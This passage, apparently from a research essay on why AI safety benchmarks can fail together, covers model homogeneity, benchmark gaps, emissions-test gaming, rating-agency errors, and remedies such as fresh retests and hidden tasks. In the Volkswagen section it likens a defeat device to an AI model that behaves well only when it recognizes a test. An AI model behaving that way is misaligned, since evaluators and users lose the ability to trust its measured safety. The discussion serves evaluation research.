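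Copied methods are another likely cause, as with the similar refusal training at xAI and OpenAI. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) followed two openly documented training processes and found that preference optimization, which trains a model to give the answers raters prefer, brought the models' answers closer in meaning, while some differences in form, such as the use of headings, grew. Rival chatbots' replies could therefore look quite different and still share the same mistake.

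*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the similarity to a stage before instruction tuning. Using metaphors as a test case, it found that instruction tuning strongly amplified preferences already present in the untuned models but didn't create shared preferences where there had been none. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that leading models from different developers often gave very similar answers to open-ended questions, and warns that a developer who trains on several models' outputs may get less variety than expected. None of the three papers studied safety failures.

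### Risks that nobody's test includes

The blind-spot example assumes that all five developers neglect the same requests. Published benchmarks make this plausible, because most of them look for harms that researchers already understand well. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks by how well people know and understand the risks they test:

| Type of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
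| Known and understood | Bias, tested with fixed templates | 170 (81%) |
| Expected but poorly understood | New kinds of attack, found by automated search | 33 |
| Documented elsewhere but rarely tested as a safety problem | Worse performance on unfamiliar data | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Group behavior that appears only when several models interact | 2 |

Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they cover. A developer who passes the others may not know what the test left out.

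*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. None tested whether an agent loses its safety instructions, such as a rule never to delete customer records, when it summarizes earlier messages to save space. Any company whose agents summarize messages this way could have the problem, and none of the 40 benchmarks would reveal it, though the company's private tests might.

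Language is a larger gap in the common tests. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, found that most test only in English and that the best-known ones concentrate on familiar risks. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models with prompts in 12 South Asian languages and found that 18.7% of the replies were unsafe. The rates varied widely between models. Qwen gave unsafe replies 49.5% of the time, Mistral 45.5% and GPT-4o 20.7%, while 84% of Grok 3's replies were safe. A gap in the common tests therefore allows developers to fail together but doesn't make all their models fail alike. Some models do well anyway, perhaps because of their developers' private testing or better training.

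### How the choice of baseline changes the result

All these measures compare real models with hypothetical independent ones, so researchers have to decide what independence would look like. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the results depend on this choice. Nikhil Garg also co-authored the study by Kim and colleagues, so the criticism comes partly from within the same research group.

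Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues adjust mainly for how accurate each model is. Jo and colleagues also adjust for how hard each question is, using a standard model from educational testing:

probability that model j answers question i correctly = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the question is, and a_i is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Allowing questions to differ in difficulty removed most of the excess agreement on HELM, and some pairs of models then agreed slightly less than expected.

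This doesn't settle the matter, because Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the same models' answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models would make the questions in it look hard. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably share data and methods, the models appeared almost independent. The correlation appeared only when they added other companies' models for comparison. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Among the more varied models on Hugging Face, they concluded that some real uniformity remains. Those models formed two groups that seemed to reflect who had made them rather than which subjects they were good at.

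Kohli avoided some of this circularity by measuring difficulty from how much the 100 people disagreed about each item. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Finer categories of difficulty raised the figure to 13.5%, but at least two thirds of the gap remained unexplained on every dataset. The adjustment may be incomplete, because items that divide people aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for language models.

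The forecasting result has a baseline problem too, because some events are hard for anyone to predict. Suppose that two forecasters face questions with true odds of 50%, and that their estimates differ from 50% by unrelated amounts, typically 20 points. Each forecaster's error contains the same surprise about how the event turned out. The correlation between their errors would be

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

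even though their mistakes of judgment had nothing to do with each other. So part of the 0.77 reflects unpredictable events. It can't all do so, since the human forecasters' average squared error was 0.084, roughly half that of the models. Better forecasts were possible, and the three models mostly missed them together. The claim that three models count as 1.2 is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how alike their judgment is.

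For safety, the right baseline depends on what we want to know. An analyst who adjusted for difficulty would correctly find no excess correlation among the five models with a shared gap, because they fail independently within it. But a patient who asks all five a question from the gap still faces a joint failure rate millions of times higher than the separate failure rates imply. Jo and colleagues' argument is more relevant to the cause of the correlation. If some requests are hard for every model whatever its developer does, then shared benchmarks didn't create the correlation, and more varied benchmarks wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

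### Is uniformity as harmful as it seems?

Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to screen the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers picked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With language models, about 20% got none.

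Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that such results sound worse than they are. With a fixed number of jobs and one job per person, the same number of people end up without a job whether employers use one algorithm or twenty. Using a single algorithm changes which people miss out, and it isn't clear that the change is for the worse.

That reply doesn't carry over well to safety tests. A benchmark with a pass mark has no fixed number of places, and one chatbot's unsafe answer doesn't prevent another from giving the same answer. Hedden and Raghavan note that uniformity probably would exclude more people when the number of places isn't limited, and they leave medicine and criminal justice for future work.

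Some of their caution still applies. As in the earlier example of fifty variants, correlation changes how unsafe passes are distributed but not their expected number. Suppose ten hospitals are considering the same unsafe chatbot, and each test has a 10% chance of wrongly passing it. If they all rely on one test, there is a 10% chance that all ten buy it. If each uses its own independent test, there is a 65% chance that at least one buys it, but almost no chance that all ten do. Sharing one test also removes a warning, since with separate tests, nine hospitals that rejected the chatbot could tell the tenth.

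Hedden and Raghavan also mention Goodhart's law and consider the worry that a single algorithm gives everyone one target to game. In a model they discuss, gaming raises a candidate's result on one test by a lot, while real improvement raises results on every test by a little. Suppose a trick adds 10 points on one test and real safety work adds 2 points on every test. If that one test is the only test, the trick adds more. If buyers average ten different tests, the trick adds only 1 point and the safety work adds 2. But if a company needs to do well on only one test of its choice, having ten tests doesn't discourage the trick. So varied tests reduce gaming only if buyers combine the results.

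They take more seriously the objection that uniform systems explore too little. In their simulations, groups that learned separately identified the better of two options more often than one group that pooled all its experience, because an unlucky early result could make the whole pooled group stop choosing the better option. They add that real platforms experiment on purpose, which reduces the problem. In safety testing, the equivalent would be a field that keeps collecting data on the harms in its popular benchmarks and never learns how common other harms are.

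Uniformity also has benefits. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can find and correct a fault more easily when all decisions depend on one system. A flaw in AILuminate's judges, for instance, affects every grade, but MLCommons can fix it for everyone at once. The studies of reused test sets also showed that a test stays reliable for longer when the models evaluated on it are similar.

### What a direct test would have to measure

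None of the evidence above isolates the effect of benchmark tuning. Kim, Goel and Spiro compared existing models, which differ in data, methods and tuning all at once. Chang and colleagues controlled the data and the training runs, but they didn't tune any models to a benchmark. When they repeated part of the experiment with different safety training data, models from the same run still resembled each other much more than models from separate runs, so the effect of the training run doesn't depend on one set of safety data. The experiment didn't test whether developers who train toward the same benchmark end up with the same remaining faults.

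Competition on leaderboards gives some reason to expect different developers' errors to line up, but the effect could be small, since companies rely mostly on private safety tests.

In an experiment, researchers could take several models of similar ability, tune some to one shared safety benchmark, tune others to different benchmarks, and leave the rest alone. They would then compare how often the models in each group fail together on harms that none of the benchmarks covers. They would need to repeat the training with several random seeds, since Chang and colleagues found that the training run alone makes a large difference.

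The correlation between failures would be a misleading measure in such an experiment. Suppose that five models each fail independently on half of the requests in the 2% gap and on 1% of all other requests. Each model's total failure rate is then about 2%, and the correlation between two models' failures is 0.24. If all five developers tune to a benchmark that covers everything outside the gap and fix those failures, the failure rate halves to 1% and the correlation doubles to 0.49. Users are better off, and the chance that all five models fail together stays at about 6 in 10,000.

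The same effect could partly explain why more accurate models make more similar errors, because the mistakes they still make are mostly on hard questions. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main explanation in their data. To show that tuning to a shared benchmark does damage, researchers would have to find that joint failures on untested harms become more common in absolute terms. This could happen if, for instance, developers moved staff and training time away from those harms to raise the shared score.

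## What happened when other industries were judged by one shared test?

In two industries where people could later check the results, a shared test produced errors in the same direction for nearly every company. European carmakers cut their cars' official CO2 emissions by 30% between 2001 and 2017, but emissions on the road fell by only about 10%. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their top grade to thousands of American mortgage securities, and most of those issued shortly before the crisis soon lost it. Nobody can measure the real-world safety of AI models nearly as well, so these cases are useful evidence of how large a shared error can get.

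### What every carmaker could tune

In 2009, the European Union set binding targets for the average CO2 emissions of new cars, with penalties for manufacturers that missed them. A car's CO2 emissions are almost exactly proportional to the fuel it burns. The official figure came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle, which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. A driver ran the car on rollers for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds and covering 11 kilometers. The pattern made results repeatable and comparable, but every manufacturer knew it in advance.

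Manufacturers had many legal ways to improve their test results. The rollers had to resist the wheels as much as air and tires would on a road, but manufacturers supplied the resistance values themselves, and independent testers measured higher ones. Manufacturers could also exploit the test's tolerances and vague definitions. Air conditioning stayed off during the test. Systems that stop the engine when the car isn't moving helped more in the laboratory than on the road, because the car stood still for nearly a quarter of the test cycle.

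*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) cites one estimate that the resistance values explain more than a third of the gap between laboratory and road, and another that tolerances and other flexibilities in the laboratory explain more than half. The estimates come from different studies and may overlap.

### How the gap grew

Tietge and colleagues work mostly at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit. They compared official figures with the fuel use of about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, taken from drivers' online logs, company fuel cards and magazine tests. The average gap rose from about 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017. Their yearly estimates of emissions rely on Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers record how much fuel they buy:

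| Year | Official CO2 (g/km) | Estimated CO2 on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 51 g/km over the whole period. Real-world emissions fell by 19 g/km, and the other 32 g/km was growth in the gap between the two. The gap grew by about 1.4 percentage points a year before the binding targets and about 3.2 points a year from 2009 to 2015, then stopped growing. Tietge and colleagues suggest several reasons why it stopped, including that manufacturers had met the 2015 target and felt little pressure until the next one, and that they may have used up most of the test's flexibilities.

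Falling official figures could explain some of the growth, because the same difference in grams is a larger share of a smaller figure. But if the difference had stayed at its 2001 level of 12 g/km, the gap in 2017 would have been 10%, not 37%. Tietge and colleagues say changes in driving habits don't explain the growth either. In Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, the ICCT says the gap grew much less in the United States, where the fuel figures that consumers see are close to average real use.

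The errors didn't cancel across companies. In 2017, Honda and Mazda had the smallest gaps of the 12 large manufacturer groups, at 24%. If every company had matched them, about two thirds of the average gap would have remained.

The gap didn't widen at every company at once, though. BMW's and Daimler's gaps jumped around 2008 and 2009, when they introduced packages of fuel-saving technology, while Volkswagen's and Renault-Nissan's stayed below average for years before catching up. Timing also varied among individual models, whose gaps usually jumped when a new generation went on sale and then leveled off. Among family cars, the gaps for the Opel Astra and VW Golf jumped after redesigns in 2008 and 2009, but the Škoda Octavia's caught up only with its 2013 generation. In terms of the four-part score, an error specific to a few companies became one that all of them shared.

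Tietge and colleagues point out that manufacturers with less realistic figures could meet their CO2 targets more cheaply, which put honest competitors at a disadvantage.

Most of this was causal Goodhart, because a lower resistance value improves the official figure without changing the car. Some was extremal Goodhart. Regulators had designed the cycle when few cars had electric motors or engines that switched themselves off, so nobody had checked how well it measured such cars. Chance played little part because the test was so repeatable.

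The gap became known because outsiders had another source of data. The ICCT published its first comparison in 2012, using Spritmonitor records for 28,000 cars. By then the gap had been growing for a decade, although drivers could have noticed part of it from their fuel receipts.

### After the new test

The EU began phasing in a more realistic laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), in September 2017. According to CleanTechnica (2017), ICCT researchers expected it to cut the gap between laboratory and real-world results roughly in half, but warned that new loopholes could let the gap grow again.

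The new test helped more than expected, at least at first. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) report in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* that cars registered in 2018 emitted 30% more on the road than under the old test but only about 8% more than under the new one. The gap for the new test grew to 12% by 2023 and seems to have leveled off in 2024. These figures come from Spritmonitor and exclude plug-in hybrids.

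Since 2021, new cars have also had to record their fuel use with onboard meters. Díaz and colleagues analyzed meter data from nearly 8 million cars and found a gap of 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023, again excluding plug-in hybrids. These figures are higher than Spritmonitor's, probably because they include company cars, whose drivers have less reason to save fuel.

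The one-point rise is weak evidence of renewed tuning. The 2023 data cover only 13% of that year's cars, and a simple average, uncorrected for which cars reported, would put the gap near 23%. The size of the gap is not in itself a sign of gaming either. According to the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024), officials had planned for a gap of about 16% because no laboratory test can reproduce everything that happens on a road.

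The new test's largest error concerns plug-in hybrids. Their official figure depends on a "utility factor", the share of distance that regulators expect drivers to cover on battery power. Suppose a car emits 180 g/km on fuel and nothing on its battery. With a utility factor of 80%, its official figure is

0.2 × 180 = 36 g/km

If drivers actually cover a quarter of the distance on the battery, the car emits

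0.75 × 180 = 135 g/km

which is 3.75 times as much. The first official meter data showed an error of about this size. On paper, plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 73% less than ordinary petrol and diesel cars, but on the road they emitted only 23% less, according to the European Commission.

The error has since grown. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 exceeded their official figures by an average of 265%, and those registered in 2023 by 401%. All 14 makes with enough data had gaps above 160%. The companies' errors couldn't cancel out because every company used the same formula. A company could lower its official average by selling more plug-in hybrids, even if buyers never plugged them in. The EU made the formula stricter in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but newmobility.news (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament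 would suspend further corrections.

From 2018 to 2023, the official emissions of new cars with engines, including plug-in hybrids, fell by 16%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 1%. The true decline on the road was probably larger, because the 2018 estimate uses data from Spritmonitor and the 2023 estimate uses data from the meters. For the same years, the gap between official and road emissions is 5 to 7 percentage points higher in the meter data than in Spritmonitor's. Correcting for the switch would raise the decline to something like 6%.

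### Volkswagen's cheating

Volkswagen's scandal concerned nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air people breathe, rather than CO2. The company also broke the law, whereas the tuning of fuel figures was mostly legal. It sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with a "defeat device", software that kept emissions low during official tests, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The software beat the tests for six years, while the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit (Fortune, 2017). Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the scheme by finding that the cars' emissions on the road differed from those in the test. Volkswagen at first denied using a defeat device, then admitted it in September 2015 (Los Angeles Times, 2017).

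This was a plain case of adversarial Goodhart, and it closely resembles an AI model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Because the error was specific to Volkswagen's device, comparing its cars with those of honest rivals on the road could have revealed it, but comparing test results alone could not.

A court has since had to distinguish tuning a car for the emissions test from cheating on it. In the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), about 1.6 million British claimants accused many manufacturers of using defeat devices for nitrogen oxides. Both sides agreed that the law didn't require cars to stay within the test's emission limits outside the test. The court held that a device is a defeat device only if it senses the test and its purpose is to make emissions controls more effective during it. Evidence that the controls worked less well on the road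 was not enough.

The court rejected most of the allegations about the 20 sample vehicles from five manufacturers, but it found against a coolant-temperature device in some Mercedes cars and a fuel-injection strategy in some Peugeot and Citroën cars. According to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026), the judge added that the Mercedes device hadn't reduced the effectiveness of the emissions controls. The law firm Leigh Day (2026) objects that the judge declined to follow several decisions of the EU's highest court, so the same software could be legal in Britain and illegal in much of Europe.

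### Building mortgage securities to fit the rating

Before the 2008 crisis, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors ranked slices of the payments. Losses hit the lowest slice first, so the top slice lost money only if many borrowers defaulted. Banks also pooled the riskier slices from many of these pools into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sliced them again. Buyers relied on grades from three agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The top grade was AAA, and the seller paid for the grading.

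The agencies published their criteria, and S&P and Moody's distributed software for estimating a deal's grade, so a bank could adjust a pool until its top slice only just earned AAA. Suppose a rating model uses only borrowers' average credit score and predicts that 8% of borrowers will default when the average is 615. If 3% of borrowers with a score of 680 default and 25% of those with a score of 550 do, a pool split evenly between the two groups has an average score of 615 but a default rate of 14%. The model would underestimate defaults even though every figure the bank gave the agency was true.

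Banks could also choose their grader. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) quotes an account in which a bank that disagreed with Moody's could "tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor". In the paper's theoretical model, this choice makes published ratings too generous even if every agency's estimate is unbiased, because the seller publishes the favorable estimates. The winner's curse therefore applies to graders as well as to models.

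Skreta and Veldkamp also explain why the problem appeared so late. Sellers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, and until shortly before the crisis the agencies had upgraded more securities than they downgraded. They suggest that the problem began when securities became more complex, which made the agencies' estimates differ enough for a second opinion to be worth seeking.

Suppose, for example, that each agency's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ rating notches, and that a second opinion costs the seller the value of a fifth of a notch. The higher of two estimates overstates the rating by 0.56σ on average. For a simple bond with σ = 0.2, a second opinion gains the seller 0.11 notches, which isn't worth the price. For a complicated security with σ = 1, it gains 0.56 notches, so the seller shops around. If the seller can also ask a third agency, the average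 overstatement rises to 0.85 notches. In this example, more competition among agencies makes the bias worse, as Skreta and Veldkamp also concluded.

### One assumption about defaults

Ratings shopping can raise a rating by a notch or so, but it can't explain why so many top-rated securities failed at the same time. The agencies' larger error was in their assumptions about how defaults are related.

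Suppose that a security pools 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and that its top slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. In that case 32% of the loans default, and otherwise only 2% do. Each loan still has a 5% chance of default, because

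0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%

But the top slice now loses money about 1 time in 10. An agency could estimate the risk of every loan correctly and still misjudge the security's risk by a factor of millions.

The correlation between any two loans in this example is only 0.17, but by the variance formula for an average, the 100 loans spread risk about as well as 5.6 independent ones would. Buying slices from many banks wouldn't have protected an investor either, since the same fall in prices would have hit all the slices.

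The rating agencies' data came mostly from years of rising house prices, so it gave little indication of how many borrowers would default together if prices fell nationwide. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), S&P put the chance of an AAA-rated CDO defaulting within five years at 0.12%, but about 28% defaulted, more than 200 times as many. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that rating.

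Several types of Goodhart's law combined here. Shopping for ratings was regressional because it selected estimates that were too favorable by chance, and building pools to fit a known formula was adversarial. The correlation assumption was an extremal failure because it held while prices rose and broke down when they fell. The agencies' errors didn't cancel because they had all underestimated the same risk, and the banks designed pools to exploit that mistake.

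Investors had nothing like the drivers' fuel logs to check the ratings against, because a default was supposed to happen once in hundreds of years. The failure became obvious only when house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying. Moody's and S&P began downgrading hundreds of mortgage securities in July 2007, when investors around the world already owned them.

### How far AI benchmarks differ

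Carmakers faced fines if they missed their targets, and many investors could buy only highly rated securities. No public AI safety benchmark has comparable consequences yet, so the pressure to tune for one is probably weaker than it was in either industry.

Fuel use and loan defaults are also much easier to measure than chatbot safety. A driver can read fuel use off a pump, and a lender knows when a borrower stops paying. An unsafe reply may do harm that nobody reports, people disagree about which replies are unsafe, and the companies hold the records of what their chatbots said. If carmakers' errors went without a systematic check for a decade, a similar error in AI safety could easily last longer.

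AI changes faster than cars did. The old driving cycle stayed in use for about 20 years after its last amendment, so companies had time to learn its weaknesses and copy one another. AI safety benchmarks fall out of use within a few years, and developers replace their models within months. Developers therefore have less time to accumulate tricks, but outsiders also have less time to collect evidence about any one model.

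Volkswagen's engineers had to write the defeat device, and the High Court's definition of such a device requires a purpose. A language model can pick up similar behavior in training without anyone intending it, so a regulator would have trouble applying the court's definition to AI.

Mortgage defaults also cause more defaults, because forced sales push prices down and leave more borrowers in trouble, whereas one chatbot's failure doesn't usually cause another's. A blind spot shared by AI developers would probably be more like the fuel gap, a steady error in every product, unless attackers found a trick that worked on all the models at once.

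These two cases are well known because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often a shared test goes this wrong. Industries where a shared test worked tolerably well attract fewer investigations, and even car testing went much better in the United States than in Europe.

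## What would weaken the compounding, and at what cost?

Each part of the compounding needs its own remedy. Retesting the winners on fresh prompts is the most effective remedy for high scores that are due to chance, and it probably gives the most benefit for the effort of any remedy. Drawing test tasks at random and replacing them often should discourage narrow tuning, but it makes scores noisier and harder to audit. Evaluators need several dissimilar benchmarks to expose a blind spot that developers share, but using several makes it harder to say which developer is safer.

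### Disclosing every try

After finding that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues recommended that the site stop letting companies withdraw scores, keep every tested variant permanently visible, and cap the number of private variants per launch. Companies would also disclose how many variants they had tested privately.

A cap on variants per laboratory doesn't limit the total across the field. In the 400-prompt example, ten laboratories capped at five variants each could still make all fifty tries. If the variants' errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe variant passes would be 84%. A cap of one variant each would lower that to 30%.

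Disclosing the number of tries would help buyers discount a lucky score, but they would also need to know how similar the variants were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden variants it would take to make luck a plausible explanation for a published lead. Testing 27 variants requires the same correction as testing 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are. Similarity is also easy to misjudge. Five versions of one small model had a correlation of about 0.9 across all the test questions, but only 0.46 on the score that determined their ranking. That score gave equal weight to a small math test and a much larger knowledge test, and the math test produced 91% of the score's chance variation.

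For most leaderboard claims, the number of hidden variants tested hardly matters. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighboring models on a public leaderboard, and 391 were too small to be convincing even if nobody had tested hidden variants. The top model's lead was one of the three exceptions. It would still be convincing if roughly 13 to 17 hidden variants had been tested, but not if 27 had.

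Outsiders can't easily verify a company's count, and Yang and Chen point out that the count doesn't show whether the company fixed its list of candidates before seeing any scores. They suggest asking for a record of that as well. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, similarly calls for test builders to publish a timestamped plan of what the test will measure and how they will choose its tasks. An organization that runs its own hidden test, as MLCommons does, could count the official attempts itself, but it would miss the private runs on practice prompts.

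### Longer tests and adjusted scores

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much luck contributes to a leaderboard's top scores, without assuming a bell curve. The researchers draw a random subset of the test's tasks, rank all the models on it, and check how much higher the winner scores on the subset than on the full test. They average this excess over thousands of subsets and scale it down because the full test is larger.

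On SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, this lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The correction is small, but 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than the estimated effect of luck. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

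The adjustment takes almost no computation, but it needs every model's result on every task. It also covers only the models on the leaderboard, so it can't correct for variants that a company tested and discarded.

A longer test reduces the luck in the winning score, but the luck shrinks only with the square root of the test's length. If 500 tasks leave 0.9 points of luck, cutting it to 0.1 points takes 81 times as many tasks, or about 40,000. Xu and colleagues point out that hidden tests have the same problem, because the luck comes from the limited number of tasks and not from anyone seeing them.

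### One fresh retest

Suppose that every variant that passes the 400-prompt test has to pass again, with the same cutoff, on 400 new prompts. An unsafe variant, which passes one test 3.55% of the time, passes both with probability

0.0355 × 0.0355 = 0.13%

The table compares this rule with other ways of making the test harder to pass by luck. The third column assumes that the fifty variants have independent errors.

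| Rule | One 5% variant passes | At least one of fifty passes | One 1.5% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, at most 12 unsafe answers | 3.6% | 84% | 99% |
| 400 prompts, at most 7 | 0.06% | 3% | 75% |
| 800 prompts, at most 24 | 0.37% | 17% | 99.9% |
| 400 prompts, then 400 fresh ones, at most 12 each time | 0.13% | 6% | 98% |

The stricter cutoff is slightly better than the retest at rejecting unsafe variants, but it also rejects a quarter of the safe models, while the retest rejects fewer than 2%. The retest also works better than a single test of 800 prompts, because good luck on one set can't make up for an ordinary result on the other.

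The retest works even when the variants resemble each other. Similar variants may all pass the original test because its prompts happened to suit them, but the new prompts are drawn separately. On average, 50 × 0.0013, or about 0.06, of the unsafe variants pass both tests, whatever the correlation between their errors. The chance that at least one passes both can't exceed that average, so it is at most about 6.3%.

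Running the retest takes little compute, since only about two of the fifty variants would need it. Most of the work is writing new prompts, which a tester can safely use only once. If a company can adjust a failed model and try the same prompts again, the prompts become an ordinary reused test. New prompts from the same source also have the same gaps and style as the old ones.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get more use out of a limited supply of new items. After a developer finishes tuning and freezes a shortlist of candidates, the testers randomly split the new items, weight the candidates by their scores on one part, and measure them on the other. They repeat this over many splits and average the results. In experiments with eleven open models, the winner's score on the items used to select it was often too optimistic, and reporting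 that score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

But their average describes a way of choosing among candidates, and a hospital needs to know about the particular model it will use. The weighting in their main experiments is also very mild. Two candidates with scores of 97% and 95% would get weights of about 0.505 and 0.495, so the result is close to a plain average of the shortlist. The method allows sharper weights, and a safety test that leads to the release of one model should probably use them.

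### Limiting what scores reveal

A retest uses up new prompts, so researchers have also looked for ways to use old ones for longer by limiting how much a developer learns about the hidden items from each score.

*The Ladder*, by Blum and Hardt, proposes a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when it beats the best so far by a margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the basic version, the organizer fixes the margin in advance and the leaderboard rounds published scores to a multiple of it. Another version sets the margin automatically, based on how much the new model's results differ from the previous best model's across items.

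Suppose the record on the 400-prompt test is 12 unsafe answers. A new model fixes four of those failures and adds two others, for a total of 10. The improvement is 0.5 percentage points, which is below the automatic margin of about 0.6, so the developer sees the old score again. If the model had fixed five failures and added two, the improvement would have been 0.75 points and the leaderboard would have published the new score.

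With k submissions and n items, the error in the published record grows at worst like

(log k ÷ n)^(1/3)

instead of √(k ÷ n). For 1,000 submissions on 12,000 prompts that is about 8 percentage points, compared with 29. The guarantee is therefore a large improvement, but it is still far too loose for grades that depend on violation rates of 1% or less. Actual behavior can be much better than the guarantee. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the final rankings hardly changed. The price is that developers get no feedback on small improvements, which in safety work may be most of them.

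*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout. The analyst can study a training set freely, while a second set, the holdout, stays hidden behind a program. In safety testing, these could be practice prompts and official prompts. For each model, the program compares the average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score plus noise. After returning a fixed number of holdout scores, the program stops answering.

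Dwork and colleagues tested this on data with 10,000 random attributes and labels set by coin flips, so there was nothing to learn. The analyst chose attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them. An ordinary holdout reported over 63% accuracy, although the true figure was 50%. With the program in place, the analyst didn't overfit and the estimates were valid to within the threshold.

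That threshold was four percentage points, which would be far too coarse for many safety tests. If a model gave unsafe answers to 1% of the practice prompts and 4.5% of the official ones, the reported rate would usually be 1%. A smaller threshold needs a much larger hidden set, and the experiment's settings were already less strict than the mathematical guarantee requires.

Neither procedure does much about contamination, because both assume that developers learn about the hidden items only through scores. If a model's training data includes the items, the model does well on them at once, and the Ladder would publish the result as a large improvement. With the reusable holdout, the practice and official scores would agree, so the procedure would report the practice score. Blum and Hardt's design leaves the test questions public and hides only the correct answers. That works for sorting photographs,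 but the correct response to most harmful prompts is a refusal, so developers could guess most of the hidden answers to a safety test.

### Keeping developers guessing about the tasks

A developer can also adapt to the kind of task in a test without ever seeing the items. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for NeurIPS 2026, treats this as a game. An evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and turn the results into a score, the developer builds the model it expects to score best, and the evaluator then picks the tasks and posts the score. Society wants good performance on every task that matters, weighted by importance, but the evaluator knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know others, which is realistic for companies with large private test sets.

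Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator always uses a fixed, published set of tasks that leaves something out, the developer's best choice can differ from what is best for society. They construct a missing task that matters a great deal but that the published score gives developers no reason to improve on. The proof doesn't show that every fixed test does serious harm. The loss could be small if work on the tested tasks also improves performance on the others, as general safety training may.

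Their remedy is for the evaluator to keep its tasks secret and score the model on one of them, chosen at random. Suppose there are three equally important kinds of harm, and the evaluator has tests for violence and self-harm but not fraud. The developer knows about all three and has one unit of effort to divide among them. The model's safety on each harm is the square root of the effort the developer puts into it.

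| What the developer believes | Effort on violence, self-harm and fraud | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| The test covers only violence and self-harm | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.47 |
| Fraud has a 10% chance of being the task | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.52 |
| All three are equally likely | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.58 |

The evaluator doesn't test for fraud in any of these cases, so the gain comes entirely from the developer's mistaken belief that it might. If neither the evaluator nor the developer has heard of a kind of harm, secrecy gives the developer no reason to work on preventing it.

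Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' true importance, where B is the largest possible difference between two models on one task. In the middle row of the table, this limit is 0.93, but the actual loss compared with the best case is 0.06. The theorem therefore shows which beliefs are safe but gives little idea of how much loss the wrong ones would cause.

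A score from a single task is very noisy, so a real evaluator would use more, and each one it reveals teaches the developer something. If the scores on individual tasks have variance σ², the average of k tasks has a variance of about σ² ÷ k. After t rounds the developer has seen kt tasks, and the limit on the harm from its specializing grows in proportion to

kt ÷ (kt + number of possible tasks)

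For 400 possible tasks and one round a week, this gives:

| Tasks per round | Typical noise in the score | Leakage after 10 weeks | Leakage after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
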